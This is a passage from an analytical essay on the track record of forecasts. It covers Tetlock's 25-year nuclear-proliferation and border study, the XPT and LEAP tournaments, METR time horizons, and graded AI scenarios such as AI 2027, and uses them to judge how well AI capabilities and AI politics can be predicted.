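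Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project, mostly asked about events one to six months away. A chart that Open Philanthropy published from its records shows ordinary forecasters doing no better than chance about a year ahead. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, did much better than chance a year ahead and were about as accurate as they were four months ahead. This suggests that a good forecaster's accuracy may decline slowly, but a year is still a short horizon.

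Expert Political Judgment also included a small side study with horizons of 10 and 25 years, which Tetlock and colleagues scored after the last dates had passed in 2022. In 1988, 13 forecasters, including four specialists in nuclear weapons, estimated the probability that each of 21 countries would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters, including 11 such specialists, did the same for a slightly different list of 21. They also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation, a subject in which nine of them specialized.

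India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so the three countries counted as five events in 42 questions, a base rate of 12% over 25 years. Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases, or 23%, including the break-up of Sudan and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. The first was to always predict no change. The second was to give every case the true base rate for that horizon, which no forecaster could have known in advance. The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better).

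| Question and horizon | Base rate | "No change" rule | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
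| Border changes, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear proliferation, specialists averaged 0.034 over all horizons and the others averaged 0.057. On borders, specialists scored slightly worse than the others, at 0.097 against 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups beat the base-rate rule on borders, so the forecasters knew something useful about the subject, even though specialists had no advantage.

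Nearly all of the nuclear specialists' advantage over non-specialists came from picking out the right countries. The specialists' Brier score consists of a calibration penalty of 0.002, plus 0.078 for how mixed the outcomes were, minus a discrimination credit of 0.046. Non-specialists had a penalty of 0.003 and a credit of 0.023, so both groups were well calibrated. At 25 years, specialists gave an average of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the specialists' averages were 37% and 14%.

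Nuclear specialists caught more cases and had a lower rate of false alarms. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to overpredict somewhat, since people who study a danger have a professional interest in finding it serious.

### How fast accuracy declined

Error grew by about 0.005 a year for border forecasts, 2.5 times as fast as the 0.002 a year for proliferation forecasts. Some growth is expected because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which makes the outcomes more mixed. But this does not explain why the border forecasts worsened faster, because the base-rate rule's score worsened by the same amount in both fields, 0.08 between five and 25 years.

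Comparing the forecasters' error with the base-rate rule's at each horizon better shows how much skill was left. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the rule's at five and ten years but only about an eighth lower at 25, so their skill had almost gone by then. The nuclear specialists' error was two thirds lower than the rule's at ten years and half the rule's at 25, so they still had considerable skill.

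Some of the loss of accuracy came from poor arithmetic. If a country has a 10% chance of going nuclear in each five-year period, its chance is 1 − 0.9² = 19% over ten years and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% over 25. Most people who answered 10% or more for five years raised their estimate too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct figures. Averaging many people's forecasts also reduced the error, most of all at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters looking that far ahead disagree mainly because of random error, which averaging cancels out.

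### Would the result survive a different history?

Since history happens only once, a forecaster may look good because of a lucky outcome. Tetlock and colleagues tested for this by changing some outcomes and rescoring the forecasts. The only alternative they considered moderately plausible was Iran getting nuclear weapons between 2008 and 2022. In that case, the nuclear specialists' advantage grows slightly, because they had taken this possibility more seriously than the other forecasters had. If an arms race instead spreads nuclear weapons to Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, everyone's scores get much worse, and the specialists keep a somewhat smaller lead.

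The exception is nuclear war. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of one or more nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If a war had broken out in those ten years, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73, because forecasters who give a disaster a lower probability score worse if it happens.

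The specialists' better score on nuclear war is therefore very weak evidence that they understood the danger better. Even if the risk had been 5% every year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a war. The record also doesn't help us choose between the two groups' longer forecasts, because they gave nearly the same chance of nuclear war within a century, 40% and 42%. Most of the structural harms that people fear from AI are, like nuclear war, disasters without precedent. The best forecasters could score well on ordinary questions for years and still give only a 2% chance to a disaster that then happens.

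Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such cases. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave 5% to an event that occurs gets 3.0, one who gave 1% gets 4.6, and one who gave 0% gets an infinitely bad score. Unlike the Brier score, this gives forecasters a strong reason not to dismiss a catastrophe, though we still cannot use it to determine whether 1% or 5% was right.

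### How much the study can prove

The study is small, with only 15 specialist responses on proliferation and nine on borders, and the specialists classified themselves. All the successes in spotting new nuclear powers concern three countries, and two of those, India and Pakistan, tested weapons in the same year. The statistical tests treat overlapping forecasts about the same country at 5, 10 and 25 years as separate evidence, so the result is less certain than the tests imply.

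The answer scale was also too coarse. Forecasters could choose only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and were told to round down to zero if the true figure seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier scores, but it means the study cannot show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 4% one.

Sceptics can also argue that the questions were easy, since anyone who followed the news in 1997 knew that Sweden was not about to build a nuclear weapon. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the specialists keep their advantage even when only the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons are counted. More importantly, they concede that they deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, in which between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years. The study therefore shows that some political forecasts can be useful 25 years ahead, but it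 does not show how common subjects like these are.

The paper also extends the trends to longer horizons. It projects that, a century ahead, nuclear specialists would still beat someone who always answers 50%, while border forecasters would fall to that level after about 50 years. This is weak evidence, because the projection extrapolates from only three horizons and always answering 50% is a poor strategy for rare events.

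### Which AI questions resemble nuclear proliferation?

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that proliferation was easier to forecast than border changes because scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than anyone understands what it takes to change a border. They think four questions might be enough to reproduce the specialists' forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is threatened, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, military strikes or economic help could make it stop. Few countries have answers to all four that point towards proliferation. A weapons programme also takes years and leaves physical traces.

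By analogy, the most predictable structural questions about AI should be those with few actors, physical bottlenecks and slow change. One is which countries will be able to manufacture the most advanced chips in ten years. Another is which states and companies will have enough computing power to train the leading models, because they must order the chips, buildings and electricity well in advance. An analyst could draw up a similar checklist for these questions: whether a country has a programme, whether it has the suppliers and electricity, and whether a rival can cut off its supplies.

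The analogy is weaker for forecasting who will have dangerous AI. Unlike enriched uranium, a trained model can be copied, and it can be matched with less computing power as methods improve. Political decisions, such as the American restrictions on chip exports, also affect the bottlenecks.

Other structural questions seem more like questions about borders, because they depend on political decisions that may leave little physical trace beforehand. Examples include whether two rival governments will agree to slow AI development and keep to the agreement, whether a state will take over its leading AI company, and whether a president will use AI to stay in power. If the comparison holds, forecasts of such events could be somewhat better than base rates for five or ten years and not much better at 25. Averaging the views of many well-informed people would also make sense, since specialists on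 borders did no better than non-specialists.

Even these expectations may be too optimistic. Tetlock and colleagues predict that accuracy will decline faster when base rates are unstable. They suspect this will especially affect the best forecasters, who rely more on risks staying constant from year to year. Transformative AI would by definition upset many base rates at once. For a forecaster, a few years of rapid technical change might be comparable to 25 years of nuclear politics, in which three countries changed nuclear status.

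The gradual loss of human influence over institutions is harder to date than a nuclear test or a redrawn border, because there is no agreed sign that a society has handed its decisions to machines.

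## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Technical progress in AI is much easier to date than a loss of human influence, because researchers track it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Many short-range forecasts of benchmark scores have now resolved, and most were too low. Superforecasters, who have the best record in forecasting politics, made some of the largest errors.

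### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran it over four months. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 paper that draws on the tournament, says participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

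By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
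| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all the resolved questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It was also slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

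Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore come from general optimism about technology.

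An earlier experiment produced a similar result on benchmarks. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other tests. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated scores by the widest margin, while Steinhardt and users of the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

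### METR's time horizon

A score of 40% means something different on every benchmark, and a benchmark stops being informative once systems solve nearly all of it. The non-profit evaluator METR therefore measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success:

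*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *b* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is two thirds, the 80% horizon is 1.5 hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. A system with that horizon cannot necessarily do every 12-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR's human times are also those of newcomers, who lack the background knowledge of an established employee.

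Researchers have also questioned the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measure is therefore better for forecasting growth than for deciding what a given system can do.

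METR is also running out of hard tasks. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and reported that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### The 2026 record

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has surveyed forecasters every month since June 2025 and will continue through 2028. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Participants explain their forecasts, and the repeated surveys show how opinions change. For one question, panellists estimated what share of the panel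 would eventually say that progress up to 2030 had been "rapid". The institute first misreported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected this after readers objected.

In the survey of April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. The best measurement when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

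Forecasts about programming were less accurate. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three different ones between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the score suggests, but GPT-5.2 still reached the 2030 forecast about five years early.

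In October 2026, the writer and LEAP panellist Benjamin Todd checked a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd reports having forecast a score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel gave lower forecasts, but AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may have been too high. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

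The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI might solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were less pessimistic. Their median probability that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially assist in solving one, was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd's figure for the end of 2027 was 7%.

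A different method of analysis might have moved the 2054 date by some years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that in earlier rounds of this survey each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fitted a curve to each researcher's answers before combining the curves. Both steps involve judgement. A median of 2054 also leaves some chance of an early solution, but no reasonable method would turn those answers into a forecast of 2026.

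### Grading *AI 2027*

Some forecasters expected too much. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and judged most of the qualitative ones to be on pace. For quantities such as benchmark scores and company revenue, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half as fast.

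The overall result in February 2026 was about 0.65, and was revised to about 0.75 in July as more data came in. Progress was especially slow on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, about $20 billion a year, slightly beat the scenario's $18 billion.

The forecasters assigned these grades themselves, and the averages depend on how they weight the predictions. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, would have raised February's mean from about 0.65 to 0.75 and given a median of 0.84. Progress on time horizons was slightly ahead of what their model implied but only two thirds as fast as in a graph they had published, which contained an error. Even on the less favorable figures, the scenario, which many readers thought extreme, was closer to events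 than the median forecasts on FrontierMath were.

The group also publishes regular forecasts from a mathematical model. One milestone is an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6. Lifland had put a similar milestone in 2030 when *AI 2027* came out, so over a year of updates his forecast moved later and then returned to roughly where it started. An update in August changed the forecasts little.

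A bigger change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings for the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given this less than a 4% chance. The whole group now expects AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

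That is a large revision to base on one estimate for one company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it. Lifland and colleagues also used several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but some of these extrapolations also rely on Anthropic's own reports.

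### Why so many forecasts were too low

Good forecasters of politics start from base rates and expect little to change. This works well when wars and coups are rare, but badly when the process that produced the base rate is changing. The Millennium Prize question is an example. Mathematicians solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years after the prizes began in 2000, a rate of about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of another solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two figures almost match the LEAP experts' 10% and 20%. The experts may have reached their numbers in some other way, but someone who expected AI to make hardly any difference before 2030 would have given about the same ones.

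Forecasters also expected growth to return to an older, slower trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a slowdown once companies can no longer rapidly increase their spending on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. Todd admits that his forecast was a compromise between the fast and slow trends. LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026 fit the old trend almost exactly. They imply growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 or 3.5 in a little over eight months, a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six.

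The same panel's longer forecasts are harder to explain. Its median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and its median superforecaster by 2028. Even with a seven-month doubling time, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts' forecast therefore implied a marked slowdown, which they may not have intended.

Another mistake is to treat progress on a percentage scale as linear. Todd writes of having failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose that the odds of a system solving a typical problem double every four months. A score of 2% becomes 4% after four months, and someone who expects two more points every four months will forecast 14% after two years. The actual score will be 57%. The same steady progress looks slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near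 100%. A forecaster who extrapolates from the steep middle part will forecast too high a score, as some people who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified seem to have done.

Progress could outpace even the recent trend if AI speeds up AI research. With a constant speed-up of 1.7 times, a milestone that would have been 24 months away arrives in 14, and sooner if the speed-up keeps growing. But AI's contribution to research explains few of the forecasting errors so far. Lifland and colleagues assume in one calculation that AI was speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May 2026, and by then forecasters had already misjudged results on the Olympiad and LiveCodeBench Pro, and FrontierMath's first big gains.

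Many forecasters were also overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, whatever the outcome. Shifting everyone's forecasts upwards would not fix this, because the calibration errors ran in both directions.

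### Does this prove a lasting bias?

The misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they are not independent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect a single underlying capability. A forecaster who underestimates that capability will be too low on every test. If *n* results have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If the correlation is 0.8, the four AI results from the XPT count as about 1.2 independent results, and a hundred would still count as less than 1.3.

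Epoch AI's data are the best evidence against a universal bias in forecasts of AI capabilities. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, forecast what the best AI results would be at the end of that year.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
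| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact and one was too high. The respondents were unusual, since half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. But those who expected this later were about as accurate as the rest, so accuracy doesn't seem to have been limited to enthusiasts.

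Older evidence also weighs against a permanent bias. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and seven years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that overall they had got the pace "just right". Some people have also expected faster progress than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) described a fast scenario that had seemed reasonably plausible, in which the 50% time horizon would have reached eight hours by then. Progress had sped up, but not by nearly that much.

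Still, correlation does not excuse all of the errors. An unexpected acceleration can explain one set of low forecasts, but the LEAP panellists made theirs in late 2025 and 2026, when the XPT results and the faster trend were already public, and many were still too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra describes predicting in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By February, when METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, that forecast also looked much too low, and Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

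The record supports the conclusion that, between 2021 and 2026, generalists and many experts were slow to accept how fast AI was improving on tasks with checkable answers. It gives much less reason to adjust future forecasts upward by a fixed amount, because if progress slows, that adjustment will make them all too high.

### What capability errors do to structural forecasts

Any error in a capability forecast carries over into structural forecasts based on it, and the size and direction of the resulting error depend on how governments react. In the invented example used earlier, fast AI progress has a 50% chance, and rivals race in 90% of fast worlds and 20% of slow ones. An analyst who puts the chance of fast progress at 10% will put the chance of both fast progress and a race at 9% instead of 45%, and the overall chance of a race at 27% instead of 55%. If fast progress instead frightens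 governments into restraint, so that rivals race in 20% of fast worlds and 90% of slow ones, the same analyst will overestimate the overall chance of a race, at 83% instead of 55%.

Errors about dates can do more damage, because institutions do not speed up when technology does. Suppose that negotiating an AI treaty and building the means to verify it would take until 2031. LEAP's median expert thinks that AI able to outperform most professionals in every desk job will probably exist before 2100 and, if so, expects it around 2050. On that forecast, the treaty would be ready almost two decades early. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which would make the treaty at least three years late. An analyst could therefore correctly predict how long the treaty would take and still be wrong about whether it would be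 ready in time.

One remedy is to forecast the political response separately for several speeds of progress, so that a surprise in capabilities changes the weight given to each case without invalidating the rest of the analysis. But the analyst also has to choose the right measure of capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's general index of capabilities. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's November update, staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations to be useful. Someone who had forecast every benchmark score correctly could therefore still have misjudged how many jobs or official decisions AI would take over.

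Public reactions can also diverge from benchmarks. The people in Epoch AI's survey who were almost exactly right about FrontierMath expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

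## How accurate have forecasts of AI's politics and geopolitics been?

There is much less evidence for judging forecasts of how governments, voters and companies would respond to AI than for judging forecasts of benchmark scores. Most of it comes from a few long scenarios by people whose main interest was the technology.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some forecasters gained an advantage by taking steep trend lines seriously when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo calls this advantage "alpha", an investor's term for returns above the market's. Nardo thinks it is now under threat because these forecasters have a much better record on capabilities than on politics, geopolitics and culture, which will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and because their forecasts are already becoming less precise.

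Nardo lists some questions that now matter, such as who most influences Donald Trump's views on AI, whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, and whether job losses will set off a populist backlash. Nobody can answer these by extrapolating a trend. Many structural risks depend on the answers, so it is worth checking whether the forecasting record is as lopsided as Nardo thinks.

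### The world of 2026, as seen from 2021

Nardo's main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It tells a story for each year from 2022 to 2026, with each year building on the last. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo says he never expected every detail to come true. Even if a story has ten independent steps that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A fairer test is how many of the separate claims were right.

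Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far*, graded the 35 claims about the first three years. (The totals below are the sums of the yearly figures, which differ slightly from the printed totals.)

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

More than half of the claims were fully right, which is impressive for an essay written so early. Two of the 19 claims about 2022 and 2023 were wrong, compared with five of the 16 about 2024. Accuracy may have dropped in the third year, though the numbers are small.

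Spicer's only answer to Nardo's question is that, from skimming the list, specific technical claims seemed to do better than claims about society. Spicer spent about an hour on the whole exercise and relied mostly on intuition, and other graders reached different verdicts. Spicer considers Kokotajlo's claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models one of the most impressive, while Collier counts it as a miss. Spicer thought the claim that hype would fade in 2024 was among the worst, but a reader replied that it was completely right.

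The table below covers the main claims about economics, politics and culture. The date of the American chip controls comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

| Kokotajlo's claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| By 2023, AI revenue is high enough to recoup training costs of over $100 million | OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 | Right |
| AI does not raise GDP growth by 2026 | No large effect so far | Right |
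| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | Many more do | Right, but too low |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | It did so in late 2022 | Right event, wrong date |
| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
| Kamala Harris is elected president in 2024 | Trump won | Wrong |
| AI propaganda surges from 2024 | It grew much less than Kokotajlo feared | Mostly wrong |
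| AI censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles | This did not happen as described | Wrong |
| The internet splits into separate ideological systems by 2026 | It did not | Wrong |
| China's leaders privately bring forward their timetable for taking Taiwan | Outsiders cannot tell | Uncheckable |

Kokotajlo mentions "Harris' election" only in passing, so he may have assumed it without much thought. Even so, a scenario depends on its assumptions, and few things affect American AI policy more than who is president.

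Kokotajlo did better on economics than on politics, but Nardo's lists exaggerate the gap in accuracy between technical and other forecasts. The list of "mostly technical" successes includes the revenue forecast, which is economic, and the forecast that companies would control how chatbots talk about their feelings, which is about corporate policy. The list also omits the forecast of chip controls, the essay's clearest success in geopolitics. Some of the technical forecasts were wrong too. Kokotajlo expected AI agents to emerge from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research.

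The failed forecasts about propaganda, censorship, persuasion and the divided internet are also weaker evidence than four independent failures would be, because all four assumed that powerful groups would quickly use AI to shape opinion. Kokotajlo now thinks a political trend misled him. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to lean left and to influence public debate through their moderation decisions. He assumed that this would continue, that AI would make it more effective and that conservatives would build their own systems in response. Instead, influencing debate this way became unfashionable, many companies did less of it, and some switched to supporting Trump.

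Kokotajlo is still unsure how wrong the propaganda forecast was. The effect could be negligible, or it could be as big as predicted but unnoticed, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. A political forecast may therefore remain hard to grade long after its date has passed.

Other forecasters also did reasonably well on the economy. The typical forecast in a set that Todd reviewed was that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The accurate forecasts of little effect on output and employment count against the idea that forecasters understand only the technology, but not very strongly, since "little will change" is usually the safest forecast about an economy.

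### China and *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, forecast that China would centralise its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026. Nardo points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. The technology has advanced at roughly three quarters of the pace in the scenario. As Nardo would expect, the team was fairly close on the technology but wrong about a political change little more than a year ahead.

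But this is the only geopolitical failure Nardo cites from the scenario. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo points out that the failed forecast about propaganda belongs to the 2021 essay, and that *AI 2027* didn't really depict AI propaganda by mid-2026. The team also wrote the scenario partly to persuade. In Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland calls scenarios a good way to reach a wide audience, because a story feels more real than an abstract argument. A definite event such as a takeover of the laboratories makes a better story than a 40% chance of one. Since the story doesn't state a probability for the event, we can't tell how surprised the team should be.

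In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner also expected an all-out Chinese effort. *How did Leopold do*, an evaluation of that essay, at first contained little about China. A reader objected that Chinese spending on AI looked tiny next to American spending, and that Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips because it cared more about building up the Chinese chipmaker Huawei than about racing to AGI. The reader acknowledged not having the full figures. The evaluators agreed that they had underemphasised China, a central part of the essay, and added a section on it. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) found only one clear miss, on open-source AI, which depends heavily on what companies decide to publish.

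This sample is tiny and selective. Two of the three scenarios have the same lead author, and people scored all three because they had become famous, largely for their technical forecasts. Someone who predicted AI politics well in 2021 but got the technology wrong would probably not have been scored. This selection favours Nardo's conclusion, because forecasters chosen for outstanding technical success will tend to look worse on any other subject, even if politics is no harder to predict.

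Nardo's argument about precision has a similar weakness. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 essay over a weekend and gave a single picture of the world five years later. A team spent several months on *AI 2027*, which looked only about two years ahead yet gave wide ranges of dates. Nardo attributes this difference to politics, but Kokotajlo gives a technical reason. The earlier essay covered a few steps, from text predictors to chatbots to agents, while *AI 2027* covers many more, including new architectures and AI that speeds up its own development. The wider ranges may also just be better calibrated.

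### A restriction that did not count

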